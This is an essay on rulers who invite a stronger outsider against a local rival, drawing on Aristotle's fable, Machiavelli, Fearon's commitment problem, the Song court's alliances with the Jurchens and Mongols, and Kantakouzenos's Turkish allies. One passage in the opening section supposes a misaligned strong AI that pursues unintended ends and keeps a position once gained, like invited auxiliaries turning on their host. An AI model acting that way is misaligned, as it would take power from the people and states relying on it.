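# Inviting a stronger outsider against a local rival: the historical cases and the comparison with strong AI

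## What the pattern is, and the terms for describing it

Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, his treatise on persuasion from the fourth century BC, retells a fable about what can happen to someone who calls in a powerful outsider against a nearby enemy. A horse had a field to itself until a stag came and spoiled the pasture. The horse asked a man to help it take revenge. The man agreed, provided the horse would take a bridle and let him ride it, javelins in hand. The horse accepted, but became the man's slave instead of getting its revenge.

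Aristotle credits the story to Stesichorus, a Greek poet of the sixth century BC, who told it to the people of Himera in Sicily. They had made Phalaris their military dictator and were about to give him a bodyguard. Stesichorus told them that they had put on the bridle when they gave Phalaris the command, and that he would be on their backs if they also gave him the bodyguard, which they could still refuse.

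Later writers changed the details. In Horace's *Epistles* (20 BC) the stag is the better fighter and keeps driving the horse off their common pasture, so the horse turns to the man only after a long run of defeats. Horace's horse therefore acts out of need rather than spite, as it does in Aristotle, and whether the horse is to blame depends on which motive it had. An 1867 English version of Aesop's *The Horse, Hunter, and Stag* adds a conversation after the victory, in which the horse asks the hunter to get off and take the iron out of its mouth. The hunter replies that he has the horse under bit and spur now and prefers to keep it that way.

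Aristotle thought fables were easier to come up with than historical parallels, but that the parallels were more useful to a political speaker because the future mostly resembles the past. Several rulers have asked a stronger outsider for help against a rival. The Song court of China allied with the Jurchens and later with the Mongols, and John Kantakouzenos brought Turkish troops into a Byzantine civil war in the 1340s. Both cases are well documented, and both ended badly for the side that asked for help. Other rulers made similar requests and kept their independence. More recently, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have applied the pattern to states and companies that turn to powerful artificial intelligence to beat each other.

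### Three conditions

A few terms make the cases easier to compare. The inviter is the ruler, faction, state or firm that asks for help. The local rival is the nearer enemy against whom it wants the help, and the outsider is the third party that it calls in. A case belongs to the pattern if it meets three conditions:

- the inviter asked for the help;
- the outsider was stronger than the inviter, or became stronger through the alliance;
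- the outsider later took the inviter's land or power.

The second condition allows for an outsider that arrives with a small force and grows strong through the alliance. The outsider can gain plunder, pay, knowledge of the country and, above all, a foothold, meaning a fortress, port, office or other position inside the inviter's domain from which it can act without permission.

The first condition rules out plain conquest. Belgium and the Netherlands entered the Second World War because Germany invaded them, as Savic and Shirkey (2017) point out in *Uncertainty, Threat, and International Security*, and neither government had invited the German army. A mercenary mutiny is also different, because mercenaries serve their employer for pay, and when they turn on him there is no foreign ruler behind them who benefits. Open submission differs because an inviter expects to gain power from the alliance,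 while a ruler who surrenders to an overlord, or pays tribute to keep an army away, knowingly gives up some of his power at the start. The political scientist Randall Schweller, in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), reserves the word capitulation for this kind of yielding under pressure.

The third condition describes an outcome, which the inviter could not observe when making the choice. If we collected only cases that meet all three conditions, inviting an outsider would always appear to end in disaster, because we would have left out every invitation that ended well. Measuring the danger requires looking at all the invitations that meet the first two conditions and counting how many also meet the third.

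### Machiavelli's two warnings

Niccolò Machiavelli, the Florentine official and political writer, discussed the danger twice in *The Prince*, which he wrote around 1513. Chapter 3 deals with a province that contains several states of unequal strength. Machiavelli argues that a powerful foreigner will always find a way into such a province, because somebody inside is discontented, "either through excess of ambition or through fear", and will help him enter. The weaker states then rally to the newcomer out of hatred for whoever dominated them before. His examples include the Aetolians, a league of Greek communities, who brought the Romans into Greece, and the Venetians, who brought Louis XII of France into Italy because they wanted part of Lombardy. Machiavelli writes that the Venetians made Louis master of two-thirds of Italy in order to secure two towns in Lombardy. Louis later took some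 of Venice's own territory.

Machiavelli compares the problem to a wasting fever, which doctors can easily cure early on, when it is hard to detect, but can no longer cure by the time it is obvious. If the comparison holds, a danger that everyone can see is already too advanced to stop. He also gives a general rule, which he says "never or rarely fails", that whoever makes another powerful is ruined. He reasons that making someone powerful takes either cunning or force, and that the person who gains power will distrust a benefactor who has shown either.

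Much of the chapter is advice to the outsider. A conqueror should protect the weak states without letting them grow, weaken the strong ones, and keep every other powerful foreigner out. Louis did the reverse and lost Lombardy. He strengthened the Church and invited the King of Spain to share the kingdom of Naples. So an outsider who gets in does not always stay, and the same ruler can be both outsider and inviter, as Louis was in Lombardy and then in Naples.

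In chapter 13, Machiavelli turns from provinces to troops. He thinks auxiliaries, soldiers who fight for the inviter but obey their own ruler, are worse than mercenaries. With auxiliaries, "losing, one is undone, and winning, one is their captive." They arrive united under someone else's command, so they can turn on their host immediately after a victory. Mercenaries need more time and better opportunities, because their employer recruited them and pays them, and the commander he has put over them cannot quickly gain enough authority to harm him. The main risk with mercenaries is cowardice, but with auxiliaries it is courage, because the better they fight, the stronger their position in the inviter's country when the fighting ends.

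Machiavelli illustrates the difference with Cesare Borgia, who conquered towns in the Romagna with French auxiliaries. Borgia came to distrust them and hired the Orsini and Vitelli as mercenaries instead. When he came to doubt them too, he destroyed them and relied on his own men. Hiero of Syracuse had his mercenaries killed when he could neither keep them nor let them go. In both cases the employer was able to end the arrangement.

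Machiavelli's examples support his rule less well than his tone suggests. Four rulers or cities in the chapter borrow another ruler's army. Pope Julius II asked Spain for troops against Ferrara and avoided captivity because the Spanish lost at Ravenna and the Swiss then drove out the victors, which Machiavelli puts down to luck. Florence sent ten thousand French soldiers against Pisa and ran great danger, but Machiavelli does not report that it lost anything to them. Borgia replaced his borrowed troops in time. Only the fourth, an "Emperor of Constantinople" whom the edition's notes identify as Kantakouzenos, lost land to the men he had called in. One loss in four cases is still a bad risk when the state itself is at stake, but it is far too few to support a rule that rarely fails.

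The same chapter describes a slower danger, that of coming to depend on outside help. Charles VII of France had built up his own cavalry and infantry. His son Louis XI abolished the infantry and hired Swiss soldiers instead, and by Machiavelli's day the French horsemen were so used to fighting beside the Swiss that they did not seem able to win without them. France could become this dependent without anyone conquering it or the Swiss turning on it.

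### Balancing, bandwagoning and the commitment problem

Political scientists have two words for how a state chooses sides. Balancing means joining others against the strongest party, as Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria did against Napoleon in 1813. Bandwagoning means joining the strongest party, as Mussolini did when he declared war on France in 1940, with the German army already winning. Kenneth Waltz used the words in roughly these senses in the 1970s. Stephen Walt later redefined them around danger, so that balancing meant allying against the main threat and bandwagoning meant siding with it. The two definitions can classify the same alliance differently. Savic and Shirkey observe that scholars usually call the founding of NATO balancing against the Soviet Union, although the United States was the stronger of the two.

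An inviter partly fits both terms. It joins a stronger power, which is bandwagoning, to hold off a local rival it fears more, which is balancing on Walt's definition. Schweller cites work by Steven David on weak Third World governments that sided with one hostile power because another enemy, often a domestic one, seemed more dangerous. Schweller himself argues that states also bandwagon for gain, without facing a serious threat. Mussolini, for example, wanted French territory and had little need of German protection. The distinction between gain and threat is close to Machiavelli's "ambition or fear". The two motives are hard to separate in a real case, because a ruler who wants his neighbour's provinces will usually say he is afraid of the neighbour.

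In *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985), Walt argued that joining the strongest party is unwise because allying with a dominant power means trusting in "its continued benevolence". He thought it safer to join those who cannot easily dominate their allies, advice that inviters ignore.

The outsider's promise to go home is not enough, and the standard explanation is the commitment problem, which the political scientist James Fearon described in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A commitment problem exists when two sides would both gain from a bargain, but at least one of them will have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon's example is a pair of gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can believe the other's promise to leave him alone.

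The case that matters for invitations is the one in which power shifts over time. Fearon models two states, A and B, dividing something worth 1 each year. A would win a war with probability p₁ this year and with a higher probability p₂ in every later year. War costs B an amount c, and a factor δ between 0 and 1 measures how much next year counts compared with this one. From the second year on, A will use its new strength to demand more, and it cannot bind itself in advance to hold back. The most it can do is to let B have everything in the first year. Even then B does better to fight at once if

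δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Suppose A's chance of winning rises from 30% to 70%, δ is 0.9, and B loses the equivalent of one year of the whole prize if it fights. Fighting immediately is then worth 6 years of the prize to B. Accepting A's best offer is worth only 2.8, because B gets the whole prize for one year and a fifth of it every year after that. In this model, B fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if A never attacks.

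The result does not depend on bad faith. In the model, each side knows exactly what the other wants, and A's wishes never change. A real outsider may be honest when it signs the treaty, and Savic and Shirkey add that an honest government can still change its mind or lose office to a more aggressive one. Judging an outsider's character carefully therefore gives only partial protection.

An inviter is in B's position, except that the inviter itself causes the shift in power. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) covers this variant, in which the thing that changes hands also affects the future balance of power. Powell's examples include the Golan Heights in 1967 and Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis of 1938. Such a concession strengthens the other side and leads to further demands. A foothold is a concession of this kind, because an outsider given a fortress to fight the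 local rival still holds it when the rival is gone. Fearon mentions a way out, in which the rising side gives up or limits the sources of its new strength. In the fable, the hunter would have to take off the bridle, and the horse could not make him do it.

### Two questions

The first question is why a local rivalry so often outweighed a danger that people had already named. Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War* records an early warning from 424 BC, when the Greek cities of Sicily were fighting one another while an Athenian squadron lay close by. Hermocrates of Syracuse told their delegates that they were neglecting a common enemy for the sake of local quarrels, and that Athens was using alliance as a respectable cover to profit from its hostility to them. He asked them never again to invite allies or mediators into the island. The Sicilians took his advice and made peace, but within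 ten years envoys from Egesta, in western Sicily, were in Athens asking for help. The Athenians, who by Thucydides' account really wanted the whole island, prepared a great fleet. Hermocrates' warning had failed, but the Syracusans and their allies destroyed the expedition in 413 BC, so the third condition was never met.

The second question is whether states and firms that rely on strong AI against each other are in the same position. Strong AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most work, including planning, research and strategy. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build an AI far beyond human ability, and concludes that commitment problems add to the risk of a pre-emptive attack before one of the states succeeds. In that argument the rival state is the party that cannot bind itself, while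 in the comparison with invited armies it is the AI. The comparison assumes that an AI system could be misaligned, meaning that it could pursue ends its makers and users did not intend, and that it could hold on to a position once it had one. Such a system would resemble Machiavelli's auxiliaries, who obey someone other than the prince they fight for. A system that reliably did what its owner wanted would be closer to the prince's own soldiers, the only troops Machiavelli trusted.

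## The Song court's alliances with the Jurchens and then the Mongols, 1118–1279

When the Song dynasty came to power in China in 960, the Liao held most of the Sixteen Prefectures, a line of fortified cities and passes around modern Beijing and Datong. The Liao was the empire of the Khitans, a nomadic people who had annexed the prefectures in 938. Without the passes, the north China plain lay open to cavalry, so the Song tried more than once to take them. After a heavy defeat in 986, the court turned to defence. In 1005 it signed the treaty of Chanyuan and began to pay the Liao 200,000 bolts of silk and 100,000 taels of silver a year (a tael is a little more than an ounce).

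The peace held for over a century and cost little. *China's Tributary System and National Security in the Song Dynasty* (Huang, 2019) cites the eleventh-century statesman Fu Bi, who put the payments at less than two per cent of the military budget. They hurt the dynasty's prestige more than its finances, because a Song emperor claimed authority over foreign peoples as well as the Chinese. Zhenzong, the emperor who signed the treaty, later held grand sacrifices at Mount Tai with foreign envoys in attendance, partly to cover up the humiliation. Despite the peace, the court still wanted the prefectures a century later.

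### The Alliance Conducted at Sea

The Jurchens lived in what is now northeast China, and many of their tribes were vassals of the Liao. In 1114 a chieftain named Aguda united them and rebelled, and the next year he declared himself emperor of a new dynasty, the Jin. A Liao defector brought the news to the Song emperor Huizong and to Tong Guan, the eunuch who commanded his armies. Both saw a chance to recover the prefectures. The Liao controlled the land routes, so in 1118 Song envoys sailed across the Bohai Sea to find Aguda, on the pretext of buying horses. Historians call the resulting agreement the Alliance Conducted at Sea.

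The terms of the alliance between the Song and the Jurchens kept changing. At first each side was to keep whatever it captured. In 1120 the Jurchen ruler, Aguda, agreed to let the Song have the Sixteen Prefectures if they paid him what they had been paying the Liao. By the end of that year his troops had taken the Liao's Supreme Capital without Song help, and he was offering only some of the prefectures. The two sides settled on a joint attack in which the Jurchens would take the Liao's Central Capital and the Song would take the Southern Capital, Yanjing, on the site of modern Beijing.

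Several people warned the court that it was about to exchange a tolerable neighbour for a dangerous one. The king of Goryeo, in Korea, had borrowed two physicians from the Song and, according to the dynasty's official history, sent them home with a message that the Liao were worth keeping as a guard on the frontier, while the Jurchens were wolves and tigers whom nobody should befriend. Song Zhao, a minor official, argued in 1122 that replacing a weak enemy with a strong one next door would benefit only the Jurchens. The chief minister, Wang Fu, struck him off the rolls and banished him to the far south. That year the Liao themselves told Tong Guan that he was giving up a century of friendship for a moment's profit and preparing a future disaster. Other critics wanted to support the collapsing Liao instead of attacking it, but they received little attention, according to *重尋盟友* (*Rebuilding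 Alliance*), a thesis on Song plans to make use of the Khitans.

The Song were fighting Western Xia, a kingdom on their northwestern border, and putting down a large rebellion in the south, so they postponed the attack planned for 1121 to 1122. The Jin took the Central Capital in February, as promised. Tong Guan attacked Yanjing in May, but a smaller Liao force easily drove him off. A second Song attack failed in the autumn. Jurchen troops then took Yanjing themselves, sacked it and enslaved its people.

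In the treaty of 1123, the Jin handed over Yanjing and six other prefectures. In return, the Song promised 300,000 bolts of silk and 200,000 taels of silver a year, along with a million strings of copper coins to make up for lost taxes. The Song got part of what they wanted, but Yanjing had been looted, and the Jurchens had seen the Song fail twice to capture it.

### The fall of Kaifeng

The treaty barred both sides from sheltering defectors. Barely a month after the Song entered Yanjing, Zhang Jue, the governor of a nearby prefecture, killed the chief Jin official there and offered the prefecture to the Song, who accepted. The Jurchens defeated him and he fled to Yanjing. The Song eventually executed him to placate the Jin, but in 1124 the Song asked for nine more prefectures. The Jin emperor Taizong, who had succeeded his brother Aguda, granted two over his generals' objections.

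In 1125 the Jin captured the last Liao emperor, which left them free to fight elsewhere. In November they attacked the Song, citing the Zhang Jue affair as justification. Guo Yaoshi, a former Liao governor whom the Song had put in charge of Yanjing, defected to the Jin. By the end of January 1126 a Jurchen army was outside Kaifeng, the Song capital. Huizong had already abdicated in favour of his son Qinzong and fled south.

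The Jurchens offered to spare the city in exchange for three more prefectures and an indemnity worth about 180 years of the annual payments. Qinzong accepted, and the siege ended in March, but he then sent troops to hold the prefectures he had just ceded. *重尋盟友* describes how his court also tried to restore the Liao as a counterweight to the Jin, its former ally, partly at the prompting of a Jin envoy. The scheme failed and further angered the Jin. The Jurchens came back in December, broke into Kaifeng on 9 January 1127, and carried off both emperors and much of the court. Another of Huizong's sons escaped and continued the dynasty in the south as Emperor Gaozong, eventually making Lin'an, modern Hangzhou, his capital.

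This case fits the pattern well because the Song sought the alliance, the Jin grew powerful by absorbing the Liao, and the Jin then took northern China from the Song. But the Song never gave the Jurchens a foothold inside their territory. The war against the Liao gave the Jurchens a common border with the Song and let them see how weak the Song army was. The Song also bore some responsibility for the conflict, since they broke the treaty of 1123 by accepting Zhang Jue's city and broke the settlement of 1126 almost at once. The Jin leaders had wanted more tribute, and the scale of their victory surprised them. The historian Ari Levine thinks better military and political leadership could have saved the north even after the alliance.

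### An old enemy or a shield

Gaozong made peace with the Jin in 1142, accepting a border along the Huai River, between the Yellow River and the Yangtze, and becoming a Jin vassal. A later treaty softened the wording and lowered the payments the Song owed, but in 1206 the Song attacked and lost. In return for peace, they agreed to pay 300,000 taels of silver and 300,000 bolts of silk a year, plus three million taels at once. They also had to hand over the severed head of Han Tuozhou, the chancellor who had started the war.

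In 1211 the Mongols under Genghis Khan attacked the Jin. The Song found out that summer, when a Mongol siege of the Jin capital, Zhongdu (in modern Beijing), forced an envoy to turn back on his way to congratulate the Jin emperor on his birthday. Many at the Song court were delighted. Cheng Cheng-liang's study of the debate that followed, *謀國？憂國？* (2012), quotes a common saying of the time, that the decline of the barbarians was China's gain.

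Zhen Dexiu, a Neo-Confucian scholar, took a darker view. In a memorial written in the last month of that Chinese year, he asked what the court would do if the Mongols prevailed and invited it to join a pincer attack. He wrote that accepting would ignore the lesson of the alliance made in the Xuanhe reign, Huizong's last, and of Zhang Jue's defection, but that closing the border and staying out of the war would be no easier. The Mongols made almost exactly this proposal about twenty years later.

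In 1213 the court sent Zhen north to congratulate a new Jin emperor, but fighting blocked the road. On his return, early in 1214, he warned that the Mongols might well replace the Jin as the Song's neighbour. "Refuse them and they will resent it; receive them and they will grow arrogant," he wrote. He predicted that former Jin officials would advise the Mongols to demand the same payments and honours that the Jin had enjoyed. The Song could not survive as a state if it agreed, he argued, and would have to fight if it refused. He again pointed the court to the events of the Xuanhe reign. At this stage he thought a weakened Jin in part of the north would be the easiest outcome for the Song, and he was willing to conciliate it.

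He changed his mind that summer, when the Jin court abandoned Zhongdu and moved to Kaifeng. In July he ranked three policies. The best was to stop the payments and spend the money on the army, the next best was to return to the lower rate of the earlier treaty, and the worst was to go on as before. He argued that a government that paid the Jurchens while they lasted and then paid whoever replaced them was only buying a little comfort. By November he ranked an attack on the Jin first, ending the payments second, and helping the Jin last.

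Qiao Xingjian, a fiscal official on the Huai frontier, argued that the Song should pay the Jin so that they could hold off the Mongols. He said the Mongols were already strong enough to destroy the Jin, who "were once our enemy and are now our shield", and he cited an old proverb that the teeth grow cold once the lips are gone. Shi Miyuan, the chancellor, thought this far-sighted. Xu Qiao opposed the payments, asking how the court could rouse loyal anger in the country while paying its enemy and counting itself lucky that the enemy survived.

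Zhen and Qiao both regarded the Mongols as a greater danger than the Jin, and early in 1214 their policies were similar. Cheng Cheng-liang therefore rejects the view that the dispute, at least among the leading figures, was between people who feared the Mongols and people who hated the Jin. Zhen and Qiao came to differ over how long the Jin would last. Zhen thought the flight to Kaifeng meant the Jin was about to collapse, so the payments would buy nothing. Zhao Rutan, another official, pointed out that the unrest was mostly north of the Yellow River and that the Jin had garrisoned the south under members of the ruling clan. Cheng Bi, an adviser whom Shi trusted, noted that the Jin had come through family murders, Mongol invasion, a war with the Song, drought and locusts without falling into general disorder. He doubted that the Song would have held up as well, and judged the two states roughly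 equal.

Qiao's side was closer to the truth on this question, because the Jin survived for another twenty years. But the case for paying the Jin also assumed that they would then use their strength against the Mongols, and they did not always do so.

The payments ended without a clear decision. In 1215 the Song asked for a reduction to the earlier rate. The Jin emperor refused, saying that envoys who came with birthday greetings had no business making requests. The Song then told him that they could not move the goods because the transport canal had run dry. For several years the silver and silk stayed in government storehouses. Zhen complained in 1216 that the excuse was feeble, and that the court should have promised to resume payment when the Jin returned to their old capital. Cheng Cheng-liang credits Shi with reasoning that a Mongol conqueror would probably claim whatever the Jin had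 been receiving, so any reduction the Song won now would help them later.

### War with the Jin, and the first clashes with the Mongols

In 1217 the Jin invaded the Song. They had lost much of the north and hoped to make up for it by taking southern territory, which would also have given them somewhere to retreat. The attack ended the argument over payments to the Jin, since they were now at war with the state they were supposed to protect. Song commanders held most of the frontier. The Jin broke through as far as Qizhou, near the Yangtze, in 1221, but then had to withdraw. A peace in 1224 formally ended the payments, and the two courts stopped exchanging envoys.

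*决策框架如何对外交决策产生影响* (Yu and Zhang, 2024), a study of how the framing of a question can shape foreign policy, argues that the Neo-Confucians used their monopoly on the terms of debate to defeat the chancellor's policy of keeping the Jin as a screen against the Mongols, and so opened the way for an alliance with the Mongols. Moral language did make it embarrassing to defend payments to an old enemy, but the war raises a difficulty for this explanation, because fighting the Jin did more to discredit the idea of a screen than any memorial to the throne. Zhen, the best known of the Neo-Confucians, had also warned against such an alliance.

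The Song turned down an offer from Western Xia in 1214 to join forces against the Jin, but in 1221, before the war ended, they sent an envoy to the Mongols to discuss an alliance. The Mongols sent envoys back, though the talks produced no firm agreement.

The Song also had direct experience of Mongol armies before making any agreement with them. In 1227, while the Mongols were finishing off Western Xia, their troops raided Song prefectures on the northwestern frontier, and the local commander abandoned the outer defences. In 1230 and 1231 the Mongols wanted to cross Song territory to attack the Jin from the rear. A Song officer killed one of their envoys. Tolui, a son of Genghis Khan, then forced his way through the Han River valley, sacking Song towns, and came out behind the Jin lines. Refugees could have told people in Lin'an how the Mongols treated a neighbour in their way.

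### The agreement of 1233

By February 1233 the Mongols held Kaifeng. The Jin emperor, Aizong, had escaped shortly before the city fell, and that summer he settled in Caizhou, a town in modern southern Henan. One of his commanders had advised against Caizhou because it was so close to Song territory that supplies and reinforcements would have trouble getting through.

The Mongols sent an official, Wang Ji, to the Song to propose a joint attack. He dealt with Shi Songzhi, the commissioner for the central stretch of the frontier and a relative of the chancellor. Most of the court welcomed the chance to take revenge for 1127, and Charles Peterson, in the volume *China among Equals*, attributes the decision largely to this desire for revenge. Zhao Fan, a general, objected. He said that the alliance made at sea had also looked very firm at first but had ended in catastrophe, and that the court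 should take it as a warning. The court overruled him and told Shi Songzhi to accept.

The terms the Mongols offered the Song are uncertain. According to later histories, Wang Ji offered them Henan, but no treaty text survives, and he may have made the offer only orally. After the victory, the two sides acted as if they had agreed to different terms. The Mongols let the Song have the land southeast of Caizhou and the neighbouring town of Chenzhou. According to Enomoto's *13 世紀の東アジア情勢と高麗・大越・日本*, a survey of thirteenth-century East Asia, the Song claimed Kaifeng, Luoyang and Guide, the three old capitals in the north of the province.

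Aizong had meanwhile sent envoys to ask the Song for grain. He warned that the Mongols had destroyed forty states before they reached Western Xia, had come for the Jin after Xia fell, and would certainly come for the Song if the Jin fell. He repeated the proverb about lips and teeth that Qiao had used in 1214 and argued that the Song would be helping themselves by helping him, but they sent him nothing.

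Aizong's prediction was right, but the Song had reasons to discount it. His dynasty had taken the north from them and had invaded again as recently as 1217. Wang E, an official who served Aizong at Caizhou and lived through the siege, wrote in a memoir that the emperor was even then listening favourably to proposals for a war against the Song (described in Hok-lam Chan, *Sung Studies Newsletter*, 1974). One of Aizong's generals, Wu Xian, was raiding across the border at the time, hoping to bring him through Song territory to a refuge in Sichuan.

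The agreement also fits the pattern less closely than the alliance with the Jurchens. The Mongols proposed the attack, so the Song invited them only in the loose sense that they had sought such an alliance in 1221 and accepted this one. By 1233 the Mongols had already broken the Jin. Song help may have shortened the last siege, but it added little to Mongol power.

### The siege of Caizhou

Meng Gong, whose family had fought the Jin for generations, commanded the Song force. An ancestor had served under Yue Fei, the most famous of the generals who resisted the Jurchens after 1127, and Meng himself had fought the Jin beside his father in 1217. *History of Song chapter 412* (2022) is an online translation of his biography in the official history. Because the original is a record of his achievements, its casualty figures may be unreliable.

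Before he joined the Mongols, Meng cleared the border. The Jin commander at Dengzhou surrendered to him with five counties and about 125,000 people. Meng then stormed nine of Wu Xian's forts in one morning. Wu Xian escaped in disguise, and 70,000 of his followers surrendered. These victories, which the Song won without Mongol help, removed Aizong's best hope of rescue.

Meng asked for and received 20,000 men for the attack on Caizhou. Later chronicles add that the Song sent the Mongols 300,000 *shi* of grain (a *shi* is about 60 to 70 litres), but Meng's biography does not include that figure. The size of the Mongol army is also unclear, though one of its officers, Zhang Rou, led an assault with 5,000 picked men.

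On the way, Meng beat a Jin force of 20,000 cavalry. The Mongol commander took him hunting, drank mare's milk with him and made him a sworn brother. The two agreed that the northern and southern armies would not interfere with each other. When Zhang Rou's assault went wrong and he was hit by many arrows, Meng led his vanguard in and rescued him.

Caizhou's main protection on Meng's side was a deep artificial pool well above the level of the nearby river. His officers thought its embankment was too solid to breach, but Meng told them that only the two ends were strong. His men cut through the sides, drained the pool into the river, filled the bed with brushwood and reeds, and crossed to the wall.

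The defenders inside were starving. Wang E recorded that the price of food changed several times a day and that people were selling human flesh. His memoir, as Chan notes, stops a few days before the end, and he wrote it as a guest of Zhang Rou, who had saved him from execution. But a man who surrendered to Meng in the last days gave a similar account, saying that there had been no grain for three months and that the garrison had boiled its saddles, boots and drums.

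On 9 February 1234 Meng's troops climbed the southern wall with ladders, then opened the western gate and let the Mongols in. Aizong had passed his throne to a general and hanged himself, leaving orders to burn his body. His successor died in the fighting the same day, ending the dynasty that had captured two Song emperors. Meng and the Mongol commander divided Aizong's remains between them, and Meng took his share back to the Song with a jade belt and some of the imperial seals.

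### The march on the old capitals, and the war to 1279

After the siege, the Mongols withdrew most of their troops north, leaving Henan almost undefended. Zhao Fan, who had warned against the alliance, now joined his brother Zhao Kui in urging the court to seize the three old capitals and hold the line of the Yellow River. Zheng Qingzhi, who had become chancellor after Shi Miyuan's death, supported them. Qiao Xingjian opposed the plan, writing that he feared defeat in the field less than running out of the men and money to hold what the army took. Shi Songzhi, who controlled the nearest grain supplies, also opposed it.

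Song troops entered Kaifeng without a battle in the summer of 1234 and found a ruined city with few people left. Twenty years of war had stripped the country of food, and the Mongols had cut the Yellow River's dykes, causing floods that held up the supply columns. The commanders still sent about 13,000 men on to Luoyang with five days' rations, but the men found no food there either. The Mongols ambushed a second column on its way to join them, then closed in on the city. The hungry garrison broke out and suffered heavy losses on the retreat, and the troops in Kaifeng also went home. In December Wang Ji returned to the Song court to ask why it had broken the agreement.

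Zhen Dexiu returned to court that year but did not repeat the warnings he had given as a younger man. Cheng Cheng-liang cites a later Song scholar, Huang Zhen, who accused Zhen Dexiu of making excuses for the chancellor, Zheng. Zhen Dexiu had compared Zheng to a great physician blamed for a quack's treatment, presumably meaning that the damage began under the previous government.

The Mongols invaded in 1235. Because the Song had marched first, the invasion does not prove that the Mongols had planned from the start to betray them, though they might have invaded anyway. The attack failed, and the front settled roughly along the old border with the Jin. The Song were now worse off than before in one important respect. They had made lasting treaties with the Liao in 1005 and the Jin in 1142, and had lived at peace with both for long periods. Enomoto points out that they never reached such a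 settlement with the Mongols, and the two armies faced each other for more than forty years.

The Song held out longer than most states the Mongols attacked. Möngke, a grandson of Genghis Khan, set out for southern China with a large army in 1257 and died on campaign in Sichuan two years later. His brother Khubilai concentrated on Xiangyang and Fancheng, twin cities on the Han River that guarded the approach to the Yangtze, and besieged them from 1268 to 1273. De Re Militari's *The Mongol Siege of Xiangyang and Fan-ch'eng and the Song military* reports that Khubilai grew impatient and sent an adviser to inspect the siege. The adviser recommended a rampart between two Mongol forts to stop Song river junks and approved another 20,000 troops. The Mongols also tried to dam the river, but Song officials still found ways into the cities.

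After Xiangyang and Fancheng fell, a defensive line that had looked solid gave way completely within two years, according to Fang (2022) in *運數與南宋亡國論述*, a study of how people explained the end of the dynasty. The collapse was so sudden that many contemporaries attributed it to fate. Khubilai's court encouraged this belief by comparing the conquest to the Song's own annexation of a weaker southern kingdom three centuries before. The Song court surrendered Lin'an in 1276. A group of loyalists kept fighting along the southern coast in the name of two child emperors until the Mongols destroyed their fleet at Yamen, near Guangzhou, in March 1279, forty-five years after Meng Gong's men opened the gate at Caizhou.

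## John Kantakouzenos and his Turkish allies, 1341–1354

John Kantakouzenos called in outsiders against his own government, whereas the Song had called them in against foreign empires. He was an unusually rich nobleman of the Byzantine Empire, the Greek-speaking continuation of the eastern Roman Empire, whose people still called themselves Romans. By 1341 Turkish emirs had taken almost all of the empire's land in Asia Minor, but the emperor Andronikos III had recently recovered Thessaly, Epirus and two wealthy Aegean islands. According to McLaughlin (2017) in *An Annotated Translation of John Kantakouzenos' Histories, Book III, Chapters 1-30*, the empire faced no immediate threat to its existence when Andronikos died suddenly on 15 June that year.

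### The regency and the arrests

Andronikos's heir, John V, was about nine, and Andronikos had named no regent. Kantakouzenos, who commanded the army as grand domestic and had been Andronikos's closest friend, took over the government at once. He later argued that Andronikos had already shown what he wanted in the winter of 1329–30, when he fell ill, was expected to die, and appointed Kantakouzenos to govern. But Andronikos had no son then. By 1341 he did, and he may have been wary of leaving the boy with a powerful guardian, because his own great-grandfather had blinded a child emperor in his care and taken the throne.

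Three people opposed Kantakouzenos: John V's mother, Anna of Savoy; the patriarch, John Kalekas; and Alexios Apokaukos, an official who owed his career to Kantakouzenos. Apokaukos plotted to kidnap John V that summer and ended up confined in his own fortress. In September Kantakouzenos passed by on his way to Didymoteichon, his base in Thrace. He accepted Apokaukos's promise of good behaviour and sent him back to Constantinople. Within days Apokaukos had persuaded Anna to break with Kantakouzenos, and the new regency began arresting Kantakouzenos's relatives and dependants. On 26 October Kantakouzenos's followers at Didymoteichon proclaimed him emperor. The heralds named Anna and John V before him, because he claimed to be protecting the boy's rights.

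McLaughlin doubts that Kantakouzenos had planned to take the title of emperor that autumn. He had left much of his fortune in the capital, and a man preparing a coup would have marched his army there first. His followers' proclamation made a settlement much harder and tied him to a war that he turned out to be losing. An emperor could hardly agree to stand trial, and if he retired to a monastery, his followers could expect to lose their property and perhaps more.

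Townspeople across Thrace rose against Kantakouzenos in the name of John V. By the middle of 1342 most of his army had deserted, and he held almost nothing except Didymoteichon. He set out for the Serbian mountains with two thousand men, and only five hundred were still with him at the end, according to Edward Gibbon's eighteenth-century history of Rome's decline (chapter *Civil Wars And The Ruin Of The Greek Empire*).

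### Serbia, then Aydin

Stefan Dušan, the king of Serbia, took Kantakouzenos in, lent him troops, and refused the regency's tempting offers for him. But Dušan was not a reliable ally, because he wanted Byzantine land and had no interest in seeing either side win. Late in 1342 Thessaly recognised Kantakouzenos as emperor, which gave him territory next to the lands Dušan hoped to take. The alliance broke down over this (see *Involvement of foreign rulers in the civil war*, a history page from the Foundation of the Hellenic World). Dušan then went over to the regency, which had also been asking for his help.

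By the end of the war Dušan had taken most of Macedonia and Albania, and he soon added Epirus and Thessaly. The regency's other ally, Ivan Alexander of Bulgaria, took part of northern Thrace. These two Christian neighbours gained more Byzantine territory in the 1340s than any other outsiders, while the Turks took plunder and captives.

Kantakouzenos turned to the Turks in the winter of 1342–43. NovoScriptorium's *Turkic immigrants in the Eastern Roman State* (2019) traces the use of Turkish troops in Byzantine civil wars back to 1322, when Andronikos II sent them against his grandson, and describes northwestern Anatolia as a source of cheap soldiers for all parties. Nobody knows whether the men of 1322 served an emir or were a company fighting for pay. The men who came for Kantakouzenos were auxiliaries in the full sense, since their own ruler, Umur, emir of Aydin, led them. Umur raided the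 Aegean from his harbour at Smyrna and had been a friend of Kantakouzenos since the previous reign.

Umur landed at the mouth of the river Hebros and marched inland to Didymoteichon, where Kantakouzenos's wife Eirene was holding out without her husband. FHW presents this as an alliance that Kantakouzenos sought. Doukas, a fifteenth-century Greek historian translated by Magoulias (1975) as *Decline and Fall of Byzantium to the Ottoman Turks*, insists that nobody had invited Umur. In his version, the emir arrived with more than forty ships and used the friendship as a cover for exploring Thrace. While he waited at Didymoteichon with about a thousand men, the rest of his force plundered the coast from Gallipoli to Selymbria. Umur went home with many captives.

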